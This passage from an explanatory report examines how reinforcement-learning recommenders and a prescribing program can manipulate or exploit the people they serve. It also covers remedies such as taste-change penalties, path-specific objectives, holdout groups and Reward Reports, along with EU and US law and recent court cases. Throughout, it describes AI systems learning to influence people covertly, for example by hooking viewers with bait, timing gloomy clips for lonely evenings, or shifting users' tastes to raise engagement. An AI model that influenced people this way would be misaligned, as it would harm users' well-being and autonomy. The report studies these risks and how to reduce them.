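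This is the exogenous feedback that Gilbert and colleagues describe, and it is a problem for academic experiments too. Liu and colleagues used a fixed collection of videos. Yu and colleagues changed the recommendations of a few hundred people, too few for any news channel to notice. If recommenders have their largest effect on which videos people make, the reassuring results about what viewers think could be accurate and still miss it.

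### Why these studies can't isolate RL

People outside YouTube can see a viewer's history and the resulting page, but not how YouTube trained the models that produced it. A model that predicts clicks and an RL policy would both suggest more diet videos to someone who had watched ten, so the bots and browsing records can't be used to tell them apart. YouTube's homepage combines both kinds of model, which makes this even harder.

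The randomised trials reveal little about the effects of RL either. The website that Liu and colleagues built chose its suggestions by a fixed rule and learned nothing from the participants. Yu and colleagues changed the watch history that YouTube received, which would alter the recommendations of any personalised system. Luo and colleagues describe how the Chinese platform ranked videos by a score that combined predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, with weights that suited the company's business goals. The system retrained in batches, not in real time. Conventional recommenders work this way, and Luo and colleagues don't say whether this one used RL.

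A trial that isolated the effect of RL would randomly assign viewers to two versions of the same recommender, with the same videos to choose from, the same reward and equally fresh data. One version would maximise reward over weeks, and the other would consider only the next click. After several months, the platform would give both groups the same feed. If the groups then made different choices, the longer horizon would have changed the viewers themselves as well as what they were shown. Surveys could show whether viewers were glad of the change.

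Only a platform could run this trial. The nearest published comparison is YouTube's test of the Learned Ranking Function against its older hand-built formula. The two systems differed in other ways besides their time horizons, and Wu and colleagues didn't report whether viewers' tastes or habits had changed.

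## When learning from someone becomes exploiting them

Even a perfect trial of that kind would show only that a recommender had changed its viewers. Teachers, friends and novels change people too, so the result wouldn't settle whether the recommender had wronged anyone. That depends on what kind of influence it had, and four terms need separating:

| Term | Meaning | Example in a video app |
|---|---|---|
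| Personalisation | Fitting what the app shows to what it has recorded about the person | Football clips for someone who watches football |
| Persuasion | Openly giving someone reasons or incentives that they can weigh and reject | A message pointing out that it is 1 a.m. |
| Manipulation | Steering someone's choices through an influence hidden from them | Clips secretly timed for a viewer's low moods |
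| Exploiting a person | Gaining from someone's weakness or predictable response in a way that wrongs or harms them | Making the app harder to close for people who have trouble stopping |

Personalisation describes only the information an app uses, so it can be part of any of the other three. Manipulation and exploitation can each occur without the other, because manipulation depends on how an influence works, while exploitation depends on who gains and whether the gain is fair.

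### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she points out that they would earn more commission, or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, because that leaves them no acceptable alternative. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. If she makes the threat without the power to carry it out, she manipulates them, because they misunderstand how she is influencing them.

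People never know everything that affects their choices, so an influence isn't hidden just because they don't fully understand it. Susser and colleagues use the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can see roughly why the pictures are there without understanding the psychology of disgust. But if the alcohol industry had paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that people would drink instead of smoke, smokers' reasonable assumption about their purpose would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

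Most YouTube viewers probably assume that the app picks videos it expects them to watch. They are less likely to guess that it is responding to a bad week they are having. If it is, the app's aim is fairly open but its method is hidden, and definitions of manipulation differ on whether a hidden method is enough. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, counts an AI system as manipulative only if it covertly steers people towards an objective they don't know about.

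Susser and colleagues consider manipulation more worrying when it exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions and when it targets a particular person. They also note that nobody has been manipulated unless the influence worked, which is hard to prove, so they judge practices by the effects a reasonable person would expect. For example, Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. They don't consider this clearly manipulative, because drivers can see what is happening. YouTube's autoplay would not be clearly manipulative either, for the same reason.

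That may seem too lenient. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, though these are also in plain view. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to open temptation has still made their own choice, even if a weak one. Other philosophers count pressure itself as a form of manipulation, and some doubt that any definition can cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests asking instead which feature of an influence is troubling. With autoplay, the troubling feature is the pressure on tired viewers, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

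Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the competing definitions by four features:

- *Incentive*: whether changing the person would raise the system's reward
- *Intent*: whether the system reliably acts on that incentive, rather than by chance
- *Covertness*: how far the person is unaware of the influence
- *Harm*: whether the person ends up worse off

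They don't settle on a single definition of manipulation, but they think covertness is probably essential. In their view, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. Harm is harder to use as a criterion, because it requires a comparison with how the person would have turned out otherwise. Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition also covers useful systems, such as an RL program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises in order to change what the student believes.

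### Exploitation as unfair advantage

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). A chess player who attacks a weakness in an opponent's defence takes advantage of it fairly, but a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water exploits her. The hiker is better off paying than dying of thirst, so the deal harms her only by comparison with a fair one.

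It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains and nobody thinks she is exploiting the seller, so the problem can't be that the seller takes most of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with the price a competitive market would set if neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure.

Viewers mostly give their time in exchange for free videos. To apply a version of Wertheimer's test, we would ask how long they would watch if they knew what the company knew about them, could easily switch to a rival, and weren't at a low point. The test is imprecise because some pressure is harmless. Someone who has forgotten her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does nothing wrong by selling it to her.

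Still, it helps explain how an app can exploit people who are glad to have it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user may gain a little from a very moreish app, but far less than she would from a less moreish one. Like the hiker, she is better off than with nothing, but arguably worse off than under fair terms.

Another philosopher, Benjamin Ferguson, adds the condition that someone who gains unfairly is an exploiter only if they believe, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. This condition would excuse an honest mistake but not a careless one.

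### Four hard cases

Suppose a feed learns that a viewer watches longer on evenings when she is lonely. It might do this without a built-in category for loneliness, using only late hours and repeated visits to a few familiar channels. On those evenings, she would watch a friendly talk show for 70 minutes and feel better afterwards, or clips about betrayal for 90 minutes and feel worse. A feed rewarded for minutes watched will show her the clips. This looks like manipulation if she doesn't know why they appear, because the influence is hidden. It also looks like exploitation, because the company earns more by making her feel worse.

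If the talk show had kept her watching longer, the feed would have used the same fact about her and done her some good. So the wrong is mainly in how the feed uses the fact, although she might also object to the app inferring it at all. A good check is whether she would still accept the recommendation if the app told her the reason.

Facebook faced a similar accusation in 2017. An Australian newspaper reported on a leaked company document about how advertisers could target teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and said that the research wasn't meant for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider such targeting, if it happened, clearly manipulative.

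Suppose the feed uses the viewer's loneliness to get her to stop watching. A message such as "You often watch late on evenings like this. Stop here?" is persuasion. Quietly showing her duller videos until she gives up is manipulation, even though it is for her own good. Susser and colleagues describe a martini lover who agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will see them, and she decides not to drink. She has done what she thought best, but would feel manipulated if she found out about the plan.

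Neither version exploits the lonely viewer if the company only gives up viewing time. The hidden version would be much easier to defend if she had turned it on herself, since Carroll and colleagues argue that people can meaningfully consent to influence. Otherwise, the open message is better, provided that it works. Open messages can backfire, as the Chinese video platform's bedtime reminders did when they kept people awake.

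The third case is a prescribing program that is rewarded for giving fewer tablets and penalized whenever a patient complains. Suppose it gives eight tablets to each patient in two groups of 100, and 20 patients in each group end up in severe pain. In the first group, 15 of the 20 call the hospital. In the second, where more people speak little English or fear sounding like addicts, only 3 call. The program records five times as many complaints from the first group, so it learns to give that group more tablets and keep the second group on eight.

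The program hasn't manipulated the silent patients, because it hasn't steered their decisions. Whether anyone has exploited them depends on who gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts exploitation with discrimination, which means wrongly depriving someone of a benefit because of an irrelevant characteristic. A patient's readiness to complain is irrelevant to how much pain relief they need, so this is discrimination even if nobody profits. If the hospital also earns a bonus for low prescribing, the hospital is exploiting them too. The patients are in the same pain either way, and auditors who looked only for manipulation would miss this harm.

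The last case is a system that harms nobody but profits from a habit its user regrets. Suppose a man watches furniture-restoration videos for 40 minutes every night. He sleeps well and enjoys them, but wishes he had spent the time learning the piano. He understands how the app works and opens it anyway, so the app isn't manipulating him. Susser and colleagues say the same of a martini lover whose friends openly tempt her with drinks, because the choice is still hers if she gives in.

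The app may still be exploiting him, but his regret alone doesn't show that. Bakeries profit from people who regret eating cake, and few would call that exploitation. How the company responds to the regret matters more. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month. If the man answers ten minutes a night and the app keeps timing its notifications for his weakest moments, it is profiting from a weakness he has asked it to leave alone. If the app offers him a time limit and he ignores it, the case for calling it exploitation is much weaker.

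The platform could also ask viewers later whether they approve of how they have changed, but the answers they gave beforehand seem a better guide, because being hooked may make them approve.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires a manipulator who intends the influence to be hidden. People expect unnoticed causes to affect their choices, but they don't expect someone to be meddling. On this view, a recommendation policy that happens to discover which evenings viewers are lonely affects them much as gloomy weather might, and only the people responsible for the policy could be manipulators.

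*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) infers a system's intention from its designer's. If a company advertises an artificial friend that will form an emotional connection with its users, the advertisement is evidence of what the software is meant to do. The paper acknowledges that this inference becomes harder when a learned system acts independently of its designer. Systems trained by reinforcement learning normally do, since designers use it to find actions they haven't thought of.

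The case for the opposite answer rests on a definition of intent that doesn't require a mind. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. One test they discuss is whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The video app that serves bait would pass this test, since it would switch to useful videos if bait didn't keep anyone watching.

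An app that shows someone bait once, while exploring at random, has no intent to manipulate them, and Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too broad. A bandit algorithm that keeps serving bait because its data are skewed falls somewhere between this case and intentional manipulation. It reliably profits from hooked viewers, but it cannot predict that its choices will hook them.

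Another approach does not depend on intent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes philosopher Michael Klenk's view that an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but not to reveal reasons to the person. Since a method can have a function without anyone intending harm, the view also applies to automated systems. A recommender whose only function is to lengthen viewing would be manipulative even if everyone at the company wished its viewers well.

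This captures what is careless about maximising watch time and seeing what happens. But it may be too broad. An attractive thumbnail doesn't reveal reasons either, and if nearly every feed ranked by engagement is manipulative, the word no longer helps identify the worst ones.

The disagreement matters most before anyone has looked at what a policy does. Suppose analysts discover that most of a new policy's gains come from lonely viewers late at night, and the company keeps the policy without telling those viewers. From then on, people at the company have chosen the hidden influence, so even the strictest of these definitions applies.

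The company might answer that a feed has to put something first and will influence people whatever it shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to such arguments. Passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out the door to make him late for a job interview.

### Consent to being experimented on

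Exploration is an experiment on people, and PowerED, the phone program for people at risk of misusing opioids, explored under the rules of medical research. Piette and colleagues obtained approval from a University of Michigan ethics committee before contacting any patients, and every participant gave written consent. The researchers excluded people who couldn't consent, for example because they were intoxicated, and anyone in opioid withdrawal or at acute risk of self-harm. PowerED made its random early choices only from sessions whose content the researchers had already piloted. The 46 of 228 patients who found the monitoring calls a burden got fewer of them.

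Even this consent was incomplete, because when the patients agreed to take part, nobody could describe the choices the program would later learn to make.

People who use a platform usually accept one set of conditions for the whole service, which doesn't describe each experiment, and often they can refuse only by leaving. Gilbert and colleagues argue that any RL optimisation involves experiments on human subjects, and that technology companies aren't held to the established ethical standards for such experiments.

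The best-known dispute about such experiments concerns Facebook. In 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published a study of "emotional contagion", the spread of moods from person to person. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had left some of the positive posts out of one group's news feeds and some of the negative posts out of another's. The experiment involved more than 689,000 people, and Susser and colleagues note that they didn't know about it. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and the other group did the reverse. The difference was only about one word in a thousand.

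Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Critics thought it absurd to treat this as consent to an attempt to change users' moods. In a later expression of concern, the journal that published the study accepted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow US federal rules on human research. But it said the experiment might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

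The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others defended this kind of experiment. Companies change their products constantly, usually without asking anyone. If a company may show everyone feed A or show everyone feed B, it seems odd to object when it shows each to half its users to find out which is better. An untested change exposes more people to any harm and makes the harm harder to detect. The bedtime reminders support this argument, because without a comparison group the Chinese platform might never have learned that they backfired.

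This is a strong defence of tests in which both versions are acceptable and the company wants to know which serves people better. It is much weaker when the experiment tests whether a gloomier feed worsens people's mood. A tiny average effect doesn't rule out a larger effect on people who were already depressed, and Facebook, unlike PowerED's researchers, didn't screen for people at particular risk. A test also protects people only if it measures what matters to them. If a company measures only minutes watched, testing helps it find the feed that best exploits lonely viewers.

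Requiring written consent for every test would nevertheless be excessive. When YouTube's Online Matching bandit tries out a new video, the usual harm to a viewer is a dull recommendation, so a general notice and a way to opt out would probably be enough. Tests that target mood, sleep or self-control need specific consent, and trying out opioid doses needs all the safeguards PowerED had and probably more. A patient in pain who can't get a prescription without joining the experiment isn't free to refuse.

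Many ethicists hold that manipulation can make consent invalid, so a platform that tricks people into accepting experiments can't rely on their agreement.

### Who answers for a learned policy

Many people help make a learned policy. One team chooses watch time as the reward, another decides what to record, and millions of viewers, including the woman it now keeps awake, train it with their clicks. In *Beyond Possessive Agency*, Mbioh argues that people's choices on YouTube and TikTok don't belong to them alone, because the user and the recommender produce those choices together.

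Mbioh relies partly on the claim that these systems can predict measures such as watch time with over 90% accuracy. That figure has little support, and accurate prediction wouldn't show that the systems cause the behaviour. A barista can predict a regular customer's order without having caused it. The broader claim that recommendations influence what people watch is more plausible, since people watched far more news when researchers got YouTube to recommend it.

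People who produce something together aren't always equally responsible for it. Viewers don't choose the reward, and they can't see the patterns that the policy finds in everyone's data. Someone who lingered on a sad video last year couldn't have known that this would help keep a stranger awake. The policy can't be held responsible either, and it doesn't benefit from the extra viewing time, which the company turns into advertising money. The company also sets the horizon, decides what to test and can withdraw the policy. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent doesn't absolve its designers.

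How much blame the designers deserve depends on what they could have foreseen. An engineer who rewards watch time can't predict that the policy will find one particular woman's lonely evenings. After years of research on engagement, though, the engineer should expect that it might find something like them. On Ferguson's account, a company can be an exploiter if it ought to have known that its gains wronged people, so it can't protect itself by refusing to look. (Legal liability is a separate question, since the law sometimes makes companies pay without proof of fault.)

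In a hospital, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for that patient, but sees only one person who went home with eight tablets and never called. Only the hospital can compare hundreds of such patients, and it won't find any problem unless someone phones those who didn't call.

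## Limiting the harm through design, testing and law

A company or hospital responsible for a learned policy can act before the policy hurts anyone. Engineers can change what the policy is rewarded for or rule out some of its actions. Researchers can test it on a limited group, and courts and regulators can make companies take these steps or pay if they don't. The design ideas are the most precise of these measures, but researchers have tried the most ambitious designs only in simulations.

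### Shorter horizons, old records and dose ceilings

Shortening the horizon stops a system from earning reward for what it makes people want later. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that counted only the present reward changed users' tastes less than the RL recommender did, but it also earned 24% less engagement. A short horizon also misses harm that arrives late. An opioid program that ignores everything after the first week can't learn to avoid dependence. A bandit that counts only immediate reward can also still recommend clickbait if its data are skewed.

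Offline learning, in which a policy is trained on past records, avoids giving anyone an experimental dose and prevents people's responses from changing the policy between updates. The incentive to exploit users remains, however, because records can show that bait leads to more viewing. Carroll and colleagues trained one RL recommender entirely on a model of users fitted to logs of 7,500 earlier sequences of choices. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −1.24, slightly worse than the −0.08 for a recommender that learned from the simulated users directly. Offline policies also go out of date and have little data on doses that doctors seldom gave.

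A hard limit rules out the worst actions, whatever the policy has learned. The program still picks the action with the highest estimated value, but only from a permitted list. In the invented example of four opioid rewards, a program rewarded for low pain scores prescribed 40 tablets when 10 would have served patients best. With a ceiling of 12 tablets, it could do much less damage even though its reward was wrong. Engineers can check a ceiling by reading a few lines of code, which is far easier than checking what a neural network has learned.

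The ceiling has to cover everything the program controls. If a ceiling of 12 tablets applies to each prescription separately, a program that also approves refills can still give a patient 48 tablets over four prescriptions. A ceiling also doesn't help patients who get too little, and it harms those who need more than it allows, so doctors must be able to override it. Many of the Beth Israel patients whose doctors exceeded the hospital's threshold did turn out to be heavy users.

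### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues' main proposal is to make a recommender pay for changing people. They represent a person's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the chosen item as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to that person, uₜ·xₜ. An ordinary recommender maximises this value over time and doesn't care how the tastes came about. The penalised recommender maximises

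uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ u₀·xₜ + ν₂ ūₜ·xₜ

where u₀ is the person's original tastes and ūₜ is an estimate of the tastes they would have developed anyway. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much those two judgements count. In effect, the recommender has to please the person in front of it, the person who first opened the app, and the person they would otherwise have become.

Suppose someone initially values football videos at 3 and conspiracy videos at 1. Without interference, they would come to value conspiracy videos at 2, but a recommender could raise that to 5. Under the ordinary measure, it should do so, because 5 is more than 3. If the measure also adds the person's initial values and the values they would have had without interference, with both weights set to 1, a conspiracy video scores 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 and a football video scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The recommender then does better by leaving the person's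 tastes alone.

No company can observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a model on past choices, with estimated tastes as an intermediate step, and use it to simulate how people would respond to a recommender that nobody has released yet. The same model can flag a bad recommender before launch or help to train a better one. The penalised recommenders did much better by the two added standards:

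| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| RL with penalty, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the simulated users, which is encouraging because a real company would have only the model. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's value, judged by users' original tastes, as 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it still ranked the recommenders in the right order.

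The penalty reduced the RL recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but YouTube's engineers have introduced changes for gains of well under 1%, so no company is likely to accept a loss close to this size voluntarily. The loss could be much smaller in practice, since the simulation gave RL an unusually strong incentive to shift people's tastes. Nobody has published a test of the method on real viewers.

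### Removing the gain from changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system as if its actions couldn't affect *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what a system should do to it and easy for the system to do harm by trying. With this method, designers don't have to write a reward for the right beliefs.

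An ordinary system chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of R(a, Zₐ), where R is the total reward and Zₐ is the delicate state that would follow from a. A system with a *path-specific objective* instead maximises the expected value of R(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed from some default action ā. The action still earns reward along every other path, such as by matching what the viewer already likes, but not by changing the viewer.

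With a discount factor of 0.9, the app that serves bait valued bait at 134 and useful videos at 100, because hooked viewers watch for longer. Under the path-specific objective, the app values every later session as if the viewer had never become hooked and still watched bait for only 8 minutes. Bait is then worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the app chooses useful videos.

Farquhar and colleagues use the example of a robot fetching an ice cream to show that a path-specific objective doesn't stop a system from taking advantage of harm it didn't set out to cause. The robot gets a reward of 10 for taking the short way but only 1 for the long way, because the ice cream melts. A person is blocking the short way, and an ordinary robot pushes them into a river. A robot with the path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Likewise,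 an app trained with this objective would still serve bait to people who were already hooked, including those it had hooked by accident while exploring. These people most need protection, so the app would need a separate rule for them.

Removing the reward for changing users also removes it for changes that benefit them. For example, if an app scores every later chess lesson as if the viewer were still a beginner, who watches for only 8 minutes, it will never recommend chess.

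Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' work. They removed the system's incentive to change users' interests but still let it try to influence their loyalty to the service. Interests drifted more slowly, predictions stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if people are robust to unintended influence, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove.

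### What people would have wanted otherwise

Both methods need a *baseline*, an estimate of how the person would have developed without the recommender's influence. The choice of baseline can make the same change look trivial or alarming. In an invented example, makeup videos take up 10% of a girl's viewing at 12 and 40% at 14. If the baseline is her original tastes, the recommender has shifted her viewing by 30 percentage points. The shift is only 5 points if girls like her would have reached 35% anyway, and 38 points if a random feed would have left her at 2%.

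Users' original tastes are easy to record, but using them as the baseline would count growing up as harm. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare people with how they would be if they could see and consider everything on offer. Since that is impossible, they use random recommendations. But a random feed differs from no feed because it draws on a catalogue that creators have already adapted to the recommender, and it may never show people the things they would have looked for.

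Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a default policy that the designers trust. They also suggest two rougher options: assuming that tastes change as they usually would, or assuming that they stay as they are now. It is hard to know how tastes usually change when most available data come from people who have used recommenders for years. A company could also name its existing recommender as the trusted policy, and a new recommender that changed people just as much would then incur almost no penalty.

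Experiments can't fully settle the matter, because measuring a path-specific effect over many steps would require a viewer who had watched bait all month but kept the tastes of someone who hadn't. Researchers can only model that person. Harm is easier to measure in a medical trial, because a comparison group can show how many patients become persistent opioid users on the usual prescription, and nobody disputes that dependence is harmful, whereas a change in a viewer's tastes might be personal growth.

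### Rewarding well-being

Another remedy is to fix the reward. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that normally predicts engagement but switches to an RL policy when a user has seemed stressed or disappointed for about three days. That policy's reward includes emotional recovery as well as engagement. In a test with 1,000 simulated users over 30 days, the researchers report better recovery and steadier moods, with engagement largely maintained.

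The researchers, however, inferred the moods from the engagement data, labelling a day of heavy scrolling and little watching as stressed, and a day of frequent interaction and consistent viewing as happy. A system rewarded for happiness defined this way would partly be rewarded for engagement. Their analysis also found that more viewing led to both more stress and more happiness the next day. Actual reports of mood would be a better target, but they would create a new hazard, because a company could use them to detect when people are vulnerable and sell to them then.

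### Year-long comparison groups

Tests on real people don't depend on a theory of their tastes. Platforms already run thousands of experiments a year, most lasting days or weeks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), by a group of academics and former platform staff, proposes requiring platforms to exclude some users from design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would then compare this *holdout group* with everyone else, publish the results and start a new group each year.

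Holdouts are meant to stop a company from keeping a design just because it produced an early gain. The proposed metrics include the number of people still active after one, six and twelve months, survey responses about their experiences, and signs of harm such as poor well-being. The holdout group could still receive changes that directly prevent serious harm, such as showing fewer videos that encourage eating disorders.

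The group needn't be large. If 80% of one group and 79% of the other are still active after a year, about 25,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a random sample would need nearly 26 million people to include 25,600 of the heaviest 0.1% of users. The institute therefore recommends oversampling heavy users and other groups at particular risk, such as minors.

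Long holdouts are practical, since for years Meta has shown some people no advertisements and Twitter kept some people off personalised feeds. There is much less evidence that publishing the results would improve recommenders. The argument for publishing rests on the reasonable idea that companies will want to show that a year's changes left people better off.

The holdout design has a problem when the system keeps learning. The institute wants an outside auditor partly because a platform could make the new version look good by letting the holdout group's models become outdated. The platform therefore has to keep retraining those models. But if the old policy learns over the year to exploit lonely viewers, the holdout group gets that policy too, and the comparison may show no difference. To test RL, a holdout would need to keep one group on a shorter horizon or an earlier reward, not merely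 on last year's software. Even then, both groups would watch the same catalogue, so the comparison would not show the effects on creators.

### Stopping rules from clinical trials

A year is too long to wait if people are getting hurt. In many clinical trials, a committee outside the research team checks the results at set points and can end the trial early. The researchers agree beforehand on which results would stop the trial, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a treatment does nothing and the committee checks five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of seeing an apparent effect at least once. Trials therefore use stricter thresholds for the early checks.

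A hospital might halt an opioid program if 3 of the first 100 patients have serious breathing trouble. Under this rule, it would halt needlessly about 1.4% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%, and would halt about 77% of the time if the true rate were 4%. It would miss the danger the other 23% of the time, so it would need further checks. These numbers are illustrative, but any hospital would have to balance the risk of stopping a safe program against the risk of continuing a dangerous one.

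Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, compare learning algorithms in public policy with adaptive clinical trials, which use early results to limit how many patients get an ineffective treatment. Random exploration can also reveal effects of an action that an agency may have had no way of knowing beforehand. But they warn against the "advertisement fallacy", the use of methods from online advertising in fields with slower feedback and several competing aims. Persistent opioid use is slow to appear, so a stopping rule that monitors only breathing trouble would let the program keep making patients dependent.

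Video platforms could use the same kind of stopping rule for sleep or self-reported regret. A rule to stop after a clear rise in night-time use could have ended the Chinese platform's bedtime reminders sooner. But a team that abandons a feature after a bad week learns less about benefits that take longer to appear.

### Reward Reports

Outsiders can't judge any of these safeguards without knowing what the system optimises. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers keep a Reward Report, a public record of the choices behind a learning system. In it, the designers would list the kinds of feedback and performance measures they considered, explain why they chose the actions, states and rewards, and specify what evidence should lead them to revise the report.

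Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a list of questions. They contrast Reward Reports with model cards, which are commonly used to describe a model at one moment. In a model card for PowerED, the team could state how accurately the program predicted patients' scores. In a Reward Report, the team would also explain why a patient in severe pain who takes no opioids gets the best possible score, and would commit to checking, say, whether patients had started under-reporting misuse. They would update the report as the program and its patients changed.

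The report doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it could let a regulator, a court or a colleague see that a company rewarded watch time, considered a satisfaction measure and rejected it. The researchers wrote worked examples for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. These show that someone can fill in the form, but not that a company would do so candidly or that writing the report would change a product. The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes a similar but narrower demand, that platforms using RL in their ranking disclose how they constructed the reward.

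### European law on feeds and manipulation

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms, including YouTube, must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must assess risks to minors, public health and mental well-being every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find and undergo an independent audit each year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

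The unprofiled option breaks the link between a person's weaknesses and what they see, but only for people who choose it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that default settings matter far more than optional ones. The duty to assess and reduce risks reaches further because it covers the feed people use by default. These duties apply whether or not a feed uses RL. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and its personalised recommender.

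Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies even if distorting behaviour wasn't the system's objective. The Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

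Most of the cases in dispute would still be hard to bring under the ban. A lonely evening isn't clearly a "social situation", and an extra 20 minutes of gloomy clips isn't significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, however, harm can accumulate over time, which could matter for a feed that deprives someone of an hour's sleep every night for a year. To prove such harm, a regulator would have to separate the feed's effect from everything else that kept the person awake, and the company would hold the best evidence.

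### American laws on addictive feeds

American states have focused on children. Legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. More than a dozen became law, and companies and others challenged many of these laws in court. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025 but blocked its rule on displaying the number of likes.

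These laws define an addictive feed largely by its use of information about the user or their device. The definition doesn't depend on what reward the feed maximises or over what period. It can therefore cover a personalised feed that maximises long-term satisfaction, and may miss an endless feed that shows everyone the same gripping videos. The definition is easy to enforce, and removing personal data makes it harder to target a particular child's weakness. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that chronological feeds favour accounts that post constantly. It would rather give minors a feed designed for their long-term benefit, with an unpersonalised one as the fallback if a platform doesn't know what that benefit is.

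### The trials over addictive design

The first of the Los Angeles test cases went to a jury in early 2026. The plaintiff, Kaley, was 20 and had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors found both companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 30% of the responsibility to YouTube, making its share $1.8 million.

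Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the videos and posts, because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for other people's content. The case therefore focused on features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media, and that Kaley had watched its short videos for an average of only about a minute a day.

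That focus on features limits what can be concluded about recommenders from the verdict. The jury didn't have to decide whether any algorithm had learned to exploit Kaley. A claim that YouTube's policy had learned to choose harmful videos for her would be much closer to a claim about content. The verdict also isn't final. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

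YouTube has settled the later test cases. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reported a confidential settlement in June, a month before a scheduled trial. YouTube also settled with two more young plaintiffs before their joint trial in the autumn, according to *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (The Straits Times, 2026). Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with them during that trial. The next Los Angeles trials are due to begin in March 2027, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026).

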